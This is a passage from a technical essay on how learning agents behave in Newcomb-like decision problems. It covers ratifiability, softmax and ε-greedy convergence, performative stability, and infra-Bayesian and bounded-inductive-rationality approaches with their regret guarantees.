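A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and explores otherwise, with ε shrinking over time. In Death in Damascus, the only policy it could converge to is a fair coin toss, but at any given time it strongly favours one city, so it keeps switching between the two. As ε shrinks, Death predicts each day's destination almost perfectly, and the learner's average reward falls towards 0, whereas a coin toss would earn 5 on average.

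A softmax learner can mix. With temperature β, it takes act a with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\beta}},$$

where Q(a) is its estimate for a. To go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, its estimate for Aleppo must be higher by β ln 2, or about 0.07 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature falls to zero, the required difference also falls to zero, so the learner can become greedy and still mix between two acts of equal worth.

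Bell and colleagues construct the Repellor Problem to show that softmax learners can fail too. The problem has three acts arranged in a circle. Each act's expected reward is the probability of the next act plus a bonus, which is positive only if all three acts have probability above 1/4. The bonus is larger for acts the agent takes more often. Choosing all three equally often is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and each act then has an expected reward of about 2.03. But if the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The act the learner already slightly favours is then also the best, so the learner favours it more.

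Random rewards keep the estimates from being exactly equal, and near the equal mixture the differences between them tend to grow. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature goes to zero almost surely never converges in this problem, provided it explores forever and uses the same learning rate for all acts. This failure reduces the learner's reward, because the equal mixture is also the optimal policy. Every policy that gives some act a probability below 1/4 earns at most 1/3.

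In practice, softmax learners often do converge. Bell and colleagues ran them on Asymmetric Death in Damascus with temperature n^(−α) after n rounds, so a larger α means faster cooling. They counted a run as converged if its estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. (Always going to Aleppo would give an estimate of 5, and the ratifiable policy gives 20/3.) They did 20,000 runs for each value of α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 runs for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

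The learners converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough. The curve has a kink at α = 0.5. Bell and colleagues consider it real because it appeared consistently, but they do not explain it. One possible reason is that the random error in an average of n rewards also shrinks as n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than that, chance differences between the estimates could make the learner choose one city almost every time. The experiment measures estimates after a fixed number of rounds, so it cannot establish what happens in the limit.

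In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each act with the same probability as the agent. If the agent always plays rock, every round is a draw, but paper would win, so the agent moves to paper, and then to scissors for the same reason. Five simulated softmax runs with temperature 1/log t did not settle, and five ε-greedy runs with ε = 0.01 went through cycles of increasing length. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners never converge here, and that for ε-greedy learners even the share of rounds spent on each act does not converge.

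In this problem, a learner does better if its policy does not converge. The only strongly ratifiable policy plays all three acts equally often and earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 per round, the lowest of any policy. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 almost always draws and loses only about 0.09 per round.

For one-state problems and learners whose exploration fades, Bell and colleagues also prove what the shares can converge to, if they converge. Acts that each keep a positive share must earn the same payoff when the agent takes them with certainty. Also, while the agent mainly takes one of these acts, some other act must be at least as good, since otherwise the learner could stay with the first act forever. A learner in the coordination game therefore cannot split its time between a and b, even if we change the payoffs so that both coordinated outcomes pay 1.

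In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so a learner of this type cannot split its time either. But these results do not rule out that it one-boxes almost all the time. Suppose an ε-greedy learner estimates each act's value by the average of all its past rewards and has mostly one-boxed. When it explores two-boxing, it gets 15, which can lift its estimate for two-boxing above 10 and make it switch. The predictor sees the new policy and leaves the box empty, so two-boxing now earns 5. After roughly one such round for each round of exploration, the estimate falls below 10 again and the learner returns to one-boxing.

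As exploration becomes rarer, the share of two-boxing goes to zero and the average reward approaches 10. The policy never converges, so this is consistent with the theorem. The same learner can also get stuck on two-boxing if it finds too many empty boxes early and its estimate for one-boxing falls below 5.

### Zero external regret and performative stability

Strong ratifiability is closely related to external regret, the loss against the best fixed act when the predictor's past responses stay as they were. Suppose an agent repeats a policy π in a one-state process. Its expected external regret per round is

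$$\max_b q_\pi(b) - \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_\pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\max_b q_\pi(b) - q_\pi(a)\Big].$$

No term in the last sum is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when every act that π takes has the highest q_π, which is the definition of strong ratifiability. A learner with sublinear external regret in a continuous process can therefore converge only to a ratifiable policy.

Policies with zero external regret can therefore differ in policy regret. The ratifiable policy in Asymmetric Death in Damascus has neither. In the coordination game, choosing a with probability 1/3 has no external regret but a policy regret of 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 per round. The equivalence is limited to one-state processes because, in processes with more states, acts can change later states and the best act may differ from state to state.

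For predictive models that influence their own data, the counterpart of a ratifiable policy is a performatively stable model, which is best for the data that result from its own use. A performatively optimal model minimises PR, the loss after the data have reacted to the model. A small example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose an app announces the probability θ that a shop will sell out of some product. The announcement makes customers hurry, so the shop actually sells out with probability 0.2 + 0.5θ. The app's loss is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the shop sells out and 0 otherwise. On given data, the best forecast is the true frequency, so the only stable forecast solves θ = 0.2 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 0.4 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Taking the customers' reaction into account, the expected loss is

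$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = (0.2+0.5\theta)(1-\theta)^2 + (0.8-0.5\theta)\theta^2 = 0.2 + 0.1\theta,$$

so the optimal forecast is 0, with a loss of 0.2.

If the developers start with this forecast and keep refitting the model to the latest data, the forecast rises to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches 0.4. Each refit matches the data collected under the previous forecast but increases the loss. An act-value learner drifts away from one-boxing for the same reason. Someone might still prefer the stable model, because its forecast of 40% matches how often the shop sells out. The forecast that minimises the loss is 0%, even though the shop then sells out 20% of the time.

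### Do reinforcement learners come to one-box?

In a comment on Finnveden's post, Kosoy claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem. Finnveden broadly agrees, at least for learners that do not build a model of their environment. But a theorem by Bell and colleagues implies that if a learner estimates the value of each act and never stops exploring, it can converge only to two-boxing.

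The two claims concern different predictors. Kosoy's reasoning fits the act-matching predictor. With that predictor, one-boxing pays more than two-boxing whatever the agent's policy, so always one-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem are of this kind and amount to ordinary Markov decision processes. They chose the probability-reading predictor because they consider it more realistic for AI. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone who knows its source code can predict the probabilities it uses.

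They also expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like. Suppose the predictor matches the agent's act in a share m of the rounds, picked at random, and reads its probability p of one-boxing in the rest. Then

$$q(\text{one-box}) - q(\text{two-box}) = 10m - 5,$$

while the value of the policy is 5 + 5p whatever m is. One-boxing is therefore always the best policy, but it is the only ratifiable one when m is above 1/2, and two-boxing is when m is below 1/2. A learner can thus reach the best policy in a partly Newcomb-like environment if its acts are correlated strongly enough with the rewards.

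Kosoy makes a similar distinction later in the discussion. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, she expects the agent to one-box, because it can learn that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor analyses only the source code, she expects the agent to two-box. Her first prediction also depends on the learner. A patient learner that takes its previous act into account will learn to one-box. A learner that treats every round as the same situation and looks only at immediate rewards finds that two-boxing yields 5 more whatever it did before, so it can settle only on two-boxing. The claim about "any reinforcement learning algorithm" is therefore too broad even for a predictor that learns from past choices.

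The source of the reward can also affect what a learner comes to do. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. If the overseer sees how much money the agent has made, the agent's own decision theory determines whether it one-boxes. If the overseer sees only the act and must estimate the payoff, the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's choice. With a 90% accurate predictor and Nozick's payoffs, an overseer who uses conditional probabilities gives one-boxing a score of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. An overseer who uses causal probabilities always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing. Oesterheld leaves out the learning process, but a learner that received the causal scores would come to two-box even if the predictions matched its acts.

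### Ratifiability as a norm of rationality

The fact that learners end up at ratifiable policies does not show that they should. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must choose a ratifiable option. One argument for this requirement draws on a case by Andy Egan, in which an assassin is deciding whether to pull the trigger and knows that people who pull it tend to have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Egan objects that causal decision theory overlooks what pulling the trigger would reveal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, versions of the theory that require ratifiability do take this evidence into account, because they evaluate pulling the trigger on the assumption that the assassin pulls it.

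Skyrms also argues that an agent with enough self-knowledge is already certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. Suppose an agent will learn something, perhaps only by thinking further, and will then take the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose it also knows which act it would take after each thing it might learn. If it would take A after either of two results, A is best given each result and therefore also best given that one of the two occurs. When the agent learns that it will take A, it learns only that one of these results occurs, so A is best given that the agent will take A. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must be certain from the start that it will two-box.

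The argument assumes that the agent will maximise causal expected utility once it has its evidence, and someone who favours one-boxing would reject that assumption. The argument also cannot apply when no act is ratifiable. Skyrms gives an example in which a "mean demon" predicts the agent's act and punishes it, and the agent cannot randomise.

Game theory also gives ratifiability some support. In a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response, only policies that maximise the agent's guaranteed payoff can be ratifiable. Some agents that learn act values therefore learn to play each move with equal probability in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy.

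When several options are ratifiable, ratifiability does not determine which to choose. Skyrms models deliberation as the agent gradually shifting probability towards the act that currently looks better, until the probabilities stop changing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz mostly likes this model but worries that it can lead to a suboptimal equilibrium. In the coordination game, an agent that starts with a probability below 1/3 of choosing a finds b better and moves towards always choosing b, which earns 1 instead of the 2 it would earn by always choosing a.

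Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose choosing between two options by their degrees of ratifiability. The degree of A is U(A | A) − U(B | A), and the agent should prefer the option with the higher degree. In the coordination game this gives 2 for a and 1 for b, so the agent rightly chooses a. But if b instead pays 1.5 when the opponent plays a, the degree of a falls to 0.5 and the proposal recommends b, although always playing a still earns 2 and always playing b earns 1. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than every alternative.

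Mixed policies raise a different difficulty. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both accept that rational deliberation can end in probabilities over the options instead of a single option, and that the agent may then regret the option that results. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the option, and Joyce denies it. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood hold that deliberation should settle on an option. This is less of a problem for a learning agent, because we evaluate its policy, and a policy may randomise.

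The more serious objection is that a ratifiable policy can earn far less than another available policy. In Newcomb's problem it earns half as much, and in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors it is the worst policy. Causal decision theorists can reply that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but that two-boxing is still the rational act once the boxes are in place. On this view, ratifiability is a standard for acts in circumstances the agent can no longer change. But a learner that faces the predictor repeatedly affects the contents of future boxes through its policy, so the value of the whole policy is the better standard for what it has learned.

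## Guarantees measured against incomplete hypotheses

Low regret within a class of environments does not guarantee good performance outside it. For example, the section on regret described a policy that learns every bandit but keeps playing the worse act B while its observations alternate.

Newcomb-like environments are especially likely to fall outside an agent's hypothesis class. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy points out that a predictor that can simulate the agent is at least as complex as the agent, whereas the agent can only work with hypotheses simpler than itself. Reflective oracles can avoid this problem, but she considers them fragile because the agents must agree in advance on which oracle and what type of prior to use.

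### Larger classes and better priors

David Matolcsi, who uses the alternating example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, checks whether a larger class would solve the problem. This class contains every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Alternation is a simple member of the class, so a learner has to handle it. But the class does not cover the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on, the numbers not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. Every environment in the class makes a long stretch of this sequence extremely unlikely, so a policy can play B throughout it and still have low regret in every environment in the class. A real environment might well produce the sequence, since it follows a fixed rule.

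Bayes-optimality helps somewhat. If the agent is certain that its acts don't affect its observations, and considers every finite sequence of observations possible, a Bayes-optimal policy never takes an act that is worse whatever happens. If the agent isn't certain of this, a bad prior can still mislead it. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent plays B until some later round. If the prior makes true messages much likelier than any other source of Morse code, the agent obeys. When the reward fails to arrive, a new message follows with an apology and a bigger promise, and the agent obeys again. It can spend a fixed share of its effective lifetime obeying such messages, although none of its hypotheses involves permanent consequences.

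A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that a predictor with a universal prior learns to predict the even bits of a sequence if they are all the same, whether or not the odd bits follow a computable pattern. It is an open question whether the predictor also learns the right probability when the even bits are random with a fixed bias. The theorem is about prediction, and an agent that chooses acts may be easier to mislead.

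### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets an agent learn one regularity without modelling everything else. For each act a, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis M gives a set M(a) of probability distributions over observations, rather than the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis gives. M is true if the actual distribution always lies in M(a). The distribution may vary within that set in any way, including in response to the agent's earlier acts.

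On AXRP, Kosoy illustrates this with an infinite sequence of bits. The hypothesis that every second bit is 0 can be represented by the set of all distributions with this property. The other bits can then be anything, even uncomputable. A Bayesian who averaged over the set would assign definite probabilities to those bits too, and these could be badly wrong.

The agent scores an act by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. In the running example, one hypothesis is that the opaque box is full with probability at least 0.9 whenever the agent one-boxes, with no constraint on what happens when it two-boxes. One-boxing then guarantees an expected reward of 9 and two-boxing guarantees 5, so the best guaranteed value is 9.

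Regret is the shortfall from this value. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret of a learner against hypothesis M over T rounds as

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(M) = \max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M}\Big( T\cdot\max_a \min_{\mu\in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\text{learner}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big).$$

Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once. A learner with low regret against all of them earns at least roughly what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

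This standard is weaker than ordinary policy regret, which compares the learner with the best policy in the actual environment. Even if two-boxing would earn 15 every round, an agent that earns 9 has no regret against the hypothesis above. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker standard because regret under the stronger one can be unavoidably large. They cite a family of environments with partly adversarial transitions in which regret against the best act in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

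Learning works much as it does in the ordinary case. If each set depends only on the current act, the agent can play the act with the best average so far and try the others at a slowly falling rate. If some act guarantees 9, its observed average can't stay below 9, so the agent gives it up only for an act whose average is at least as high. An adversary can make a different act look attractive, but only by giving the agent high rewards for it. Matolcsi also reports a theorem of Kosoy's that extends learnability to incomplete hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other.

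### How far the new guarantees reach

Suppose the agent loses 3 for each observation of a 1 and 1 for each use of act B. If its hypotheses only restrict the probability of a 1 to some interval, the same in every round, a bad policy that plays B while the observations alternate can still have low regret against all of them. When the interval allows any probability, the worst case for a sensible policy is a 1 in every round, for a loss of 3 per round. Under alternating observations the bad policy plays B, but it loses only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per round. When the interval is narrower, a long alternation is very unlikely, so playing B during one adds little to the expected loss.

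Hypotheses with a few hidden states rule out the bad policy. If every second observation must be 0, a sensible policy loses at most 1.5 per round, while the bad policy can lose 2.5. Such hypotheses also rule out playing B throughout on the square-free sequence, although none of them describes the sequence fully. Under one of them, the observation is 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9. These are a third of all positions, so a sensible policy loses at most 2 per round. The square-free sequence fits this hypothesis and has a 1 at about 61% of positions, so an agent that always plays B loses about 2.82 per round. Its regret is then about 0.82 per round, which no learner of this class can have.

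The guarantees weaken when the agent does better than its hypotheses explain. Matolcsi describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and otherwise expects the worst. It then finds a coin in its pocket. With enough such luck, its reward exceeds what its hypotheses guarantee, and it can touch the stove without incurring regret.

One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything the agent doesn't model. Matolcsi objects that such an average needs a time frame, and that lucky and unlucky stretches can outlast any fixed one. If the time frame is the agent's whole life, a hypothesis could be that the stove burns for the first half and turns things to gold afterwards, and the agent would have to spend half its life testing this. Infra-Bayesian agents with a contrived prior can also fall for the Morse code.

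### Keeping credit for branches that did not happen

An agent that updates a set of distributions in the obvious way, by conditioning each one on the observation, can abandon the policy it rated best at the start, as Kosoy explains on AXRP. That policy may accept a loss in one branch to avoid a bigger loss in another, but conditioning discards the other branches.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of them with two additional numbers. Each member of the set consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a return function g the value λE_μ[g] + b. Let L equal 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, the update is

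$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big).$$

The agent then rescales the whole set so that a constant return of 0 is worth 0 and a constant return of 1 is worth 1.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with λ = 1 and b = 0. After tails, the policy of paying has an offset of ½ × 10,000 = 5,000, for the prize the agent would have received on heads. The payment on tails contributes ½ × (−100) = −50. Before rescaling, paying is therefore worth 4,950 and refusing 0, as before the toss, so the agent pays. If the set has only one relevant member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. The offset has the same drawback as updateless choice, since it also counts payoffs from branches to which the prior wrongly assigned positive probability.

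### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the agent will pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not.

An agent that pays gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and its average loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when it has termites, and loses $10,000 on average. Evidential decision theory still recommends paying, because among agents who get the letter, those who pay have no termites. Causal decision theory recommends refusing.

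Kosoy shows how an agent that meets the problem repeatedly could learn to refuse. One incomplete hypothesis gives the infestation a 1% probability whatever the agent does and leaves open when letters arrive. Refusing then guarantees an average loss of $10,000. A learner with low regret against this hypothesis cannot keep paying, since that would cost it $990 more per round.

A rival hypothesis is that paying prevents the infestation. The agent can never refute this, because no one who gets the letter and pays ever has termites. But the hypothesis does not specify whether a letter will come. In the worst case, no letter comes and the house has termites, so the hypothesis guarantees only that the loss will not exceed $1,000,000. Even if the agent added that letters arrive in 99% of rounds, as they do while it pays, the guaranteed loss would be $10,990. The hypothesis therefore gives the agent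 no reason to pay.

### Encoding a predictor

The hypotheses so far do not include predictions. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* encodes predictions by making the predicted policy part of the hidden state. At the start of each round, the hypothesis leaves the prediction completely open. If the agent then acts as predicted, the rules of the problem determine what it observes. If it acts differently, the result is a contradiction, and that branch has no continuation. A contradiction counts as the best possible outcome, so it is never the worst case.

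With the payoffs of the running example and a choice between two deterministic policies, this gives:

| Agent's policy | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | 10 | contradiction | 10 |
| Two-box | contradiction | 5 | 5 |

The agent should therefore one-box. By the same method, it should refuse to pay in XOR blackmail but pay in counterfactual mugging, where the simpler incomplete hypotheses that Kosoy discussed in 2019 fail unless the agent can commit beforehand.

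In an earlier version, a false prediction sent the agent to a state called Nirvana. *Belief functions and decision theory* gives this state infinite reward, and mentions that a reward of 1 forever would be mathematically cleaner. Kosoy points out on AXRP that the agent's experience can't contradict this assumption, because a perfect predictor never makes a false prediction. She also explains that the contradiction can replace the infinite reward because the minimum over an empty set is infinite, which automatically gives an impossible event the same value.

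One critic objects that this builds the answer into the method. Giving certain cases infinite value so that the minimum ignores them, the critic argues, is no different from crossing them out, which anyone could do without infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy replies that what matters is the behavior an agent learns. A classical reinforcement learner can one-box in the original problem but may fail to reach the optimal reward in arbitrary repeated Newcomb-like games. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the optimal reward in such games under a condition called pseudocausality.

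The reply only partly meets the objection. An agent whose class includes a hypothesis about a perfect predictor must learn to one-box to have low regret, but someone still has to put that hypothesis into the class. Kosoy describes infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a desideratum, not an algorithm. She acknowledges that Exp3 could solve such problems by trying out whole policies, but thinks that blind trial and error misses the point, which is to exploit regularities in the world.

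The encoding is also easiest to apply to deterministic agents, though Kosoy believes a more complex incomplete hypothesis could describe a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities.

### Pseudocausality

A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π that acts as π* would in every history π can produce is also optimal. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* includes a theorem that, for any pseudocausal problem, policies that are optimal for the encoded version as the discount factor approaches 1 are also optimal for the problem itself.

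Transparent Newcomb violates the condition if the predictor is perfect and fills the box only for agents that would one-box if they saw it full. An agent that would take both boxes never sees the box full, so its policy differs from the optimal one only in a situation it has zero probability of encountering.

The encoding then fails for an agent that would one-box on seeing a full box and two-box on seeing an empty one. If the predictor wrongly expects this agent to take both boxes whatever it sees, the box is empty, the agent takes both and gets 5, and nothing contradicts the prediction. The agent's guaranteed value is therefore 5, the same as for an agent that always two-boxes, so the encoding gives no reason to prefer the policy that would earn 10.

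Other versions of the problem are pseudocausal. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty only if it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. An agent that would one-box on seeing an empty box can never see one, because its choice would make the prediction false. It can therefore plan to take both boxes when it sees a full one, which guarantees it 15.

A little noise also helps. Suppose the predictor fills 1% of the boxes even when it expects the agent to take both. If it wrongly expects this of an agent that takes only the full box when it sees one, each round has a 1% chance of exposing the error, so the error has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 rounds. Over many rounds, this agent's worst case is therefore a correct prediction, which is worth 10 per round. An agent that takes both boxes when it sees a full one earns an average of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 15 = 5.1 per round.

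Kosoy argues that agents should not be expected to succeed in the noiseless version. Success requires an agent to follow its policy after an observation that its assumptions rule out completely, but a learning agent must discard any hypothesis that makes its observations impossible and act on those that remain. She concluded that pseudocausality should be part of what makes a decision problem fair, and she was willing to give up some consistency between plans and later choices to allow learning. Her critic expected more of learning agents, and she answered that an impossibility theorem probably ruled this out.

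The argument applies to agents that choose by way of hypotheses, and not to Exp3, which can learn to one-box here.

Kosoy had cited infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory, in support of pseudocausality, but she later corrected this. An agent following that theory would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of the noiseless problem, though it can still depart from updateless decision theory in more complicated cases. Suppose the agent presses button A or B and then faces a predictor that fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it had pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent might not, because it may regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable. Kosoy thinks there may be a fairness condition weaker than pseudocausality that still excludes some of the problems updateless theories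 accept.

### The 2025 regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy give general bounds for learning with incomplete hypotheses. One of their examples is a self-driving car that can predict the physics of traffic quite well but not the quirks of individual drivers. Their algorithm alternates between predicting the outcome of each act and choosing an act based on those predictions.

The predictions come from a simulated market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor makes money when the odds overstate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning and both kinds of error stay small. The bettor against overstated rewards is necessary because a forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, if the hypothesis is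 that an option's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is really 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but never conflicts with the hypothesis.

For N hypotheses, the total prediction error is at most ln(2N/δ), except with probability δ. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01 this is about 12.2, however many rounds the agent plays. (The error in a round is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure between 0 and 1, from the forecast to the nearest distribution the hypothesis allows.)

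To choose an act, the agent balances reward against information. A quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures roughly how much reward the agent may be missing because of hypotheses that it can barely tell apart from its forecast, where ε is the permitted difference. If β limits the total prediction error and α the total overstatement of reward, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

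When dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as √T. When dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any c < 1. Between these cases, the upper and lower bounds on regret differ. If dec(ε) shrinks as √ε, for instance, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), not counting the difficulty of prediction.

The result improves earlier bounds in two settings. For linear bandits with incomplete hypotheses, regret now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. The other setting consists of T episodes with H steps each, S states and A acts, where the environment may choose each transition adversarially from a set. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds there are

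$$\text{new: } H\sqrt{S^3AT}, \qquad \text{earlier: } H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

One factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different assumption about the size of the rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes with 10 states and 2 acts. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret proportional to √T.

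These bounds cover some Newcomb-like problems, because an "act" in the framework can be a whole policy for one episode, and the outcome may depend on that policy. The framework does not cover the encoding with contradictions, because every hypothesis must allow at least one distribution for each act.

### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the agent that the opening section described in Newcomb's problem. They call it the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores only the corner points of its set of scaled distributions and offsets, because the worst case always occurs at one of them and updating creates no new corners. In each round it computes the guaranteed value of every policy on a finite list and follows the one with the highest. In four two-armed bandits, the agent with a single corner point behaved identically to a Bayesian agent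 with the same hypotheses.

In another test, the infra-Bayesian agent knew only that one option paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities might change every round. It always chose the second option, which guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of paying off. Each Bayesian baseline was certain of one combination of the extreme probabilities, so some chose the first option. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the same option as their agent. Their agent would never switch, even if the first option kept paying more.

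In a further experiment, which involved learning, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents assigned this a definite prior probability. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward, and others used Thompson sampling.

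| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
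| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, because each pull of the dangerous arm then adds 9.6 to expected regret. On this reading, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids that arm. In a safe world, avoiding it adds 0.4 to regret per round, which explains the median of 39.6.

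The large advantage in risky worlds depends on the baseline's prior. By the same arithmetic, a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm gives a reward more often will avoid that arm if it thinks a risky world is more than 4% likely. The experiment therefore shows that the infra-Bayesian agent is safe without a prior for risk, but a Bayesian with a moderately cautious prior would be similarly safe.

The implementation handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also note that regret still grows linearly. A catastrophe in the "trap bandit" experiment leaves later rewards unchanged, so despite its name, the experiment doesn't test the permanent losses covered in the section on irreversible traps. Infra-Bayesian theory doesn't cover such losses either.

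### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also set a standard for agents that cannot model their whole environment, but their hypotheses contain no distributions at all. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and "promises" a reward. The agent considers some set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time, and must meet two conditions:

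1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. It covers every hypothesis in the set. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can repeatedly take a known sum x or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. Following the hypothesis "take x, and expect x" always yields the expected reward, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least x. If the agent can't predict the digits, the hypothesis "bet, and expect slightly less than ½" also does well in tests, so the estimate must approach at least ½. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and ½ on average, which it can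 do only by betting when x is below ½ and taking x when it is above.

The conditions also work when the environment refers to the agent. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option always yields ½, and the other yields 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice and always took the better option would contradict itself. Under the two conditions, the agent must eventually take the safe option in nearly every round, because following the hypothesis "take the safe option, and expect ½" always yields the predicted reward. This choice isn't ratifiable, because the other option would yield 1 given that the agent takes the safe one. The standard permits it because only rewards the agent receives count, and the other option yields 0 whenever the agent tries it.

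The same reasoning leads to one-boxing against the act-matching predictor. Every test of the hypothesis "One-box, and expect 10" yields 10, so the agent must earn 10 on average. A deterministic agent one-boxes with probability 0 or 1, so the probability-reading predictor treats it as the act-matching predictor does.

The standard requires two-boxing against the record-based predictor, which fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. If the agent can see its previous action, the hypothesis "two-box, and expect 15 after one-boxing and 5 after two-boxing" always yields the promised reward when followed. If the agent one-boxes in a share f of rounds, the promised rewards average 5 + 10f, while its actual reward averages 5 + 5f. The agent can match the promised average only if f goes to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately aim for the best reward in the present decision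 problem, regardless of the consequences for later ones. A patient learner with low policy regret would one-box and earn twice as much.

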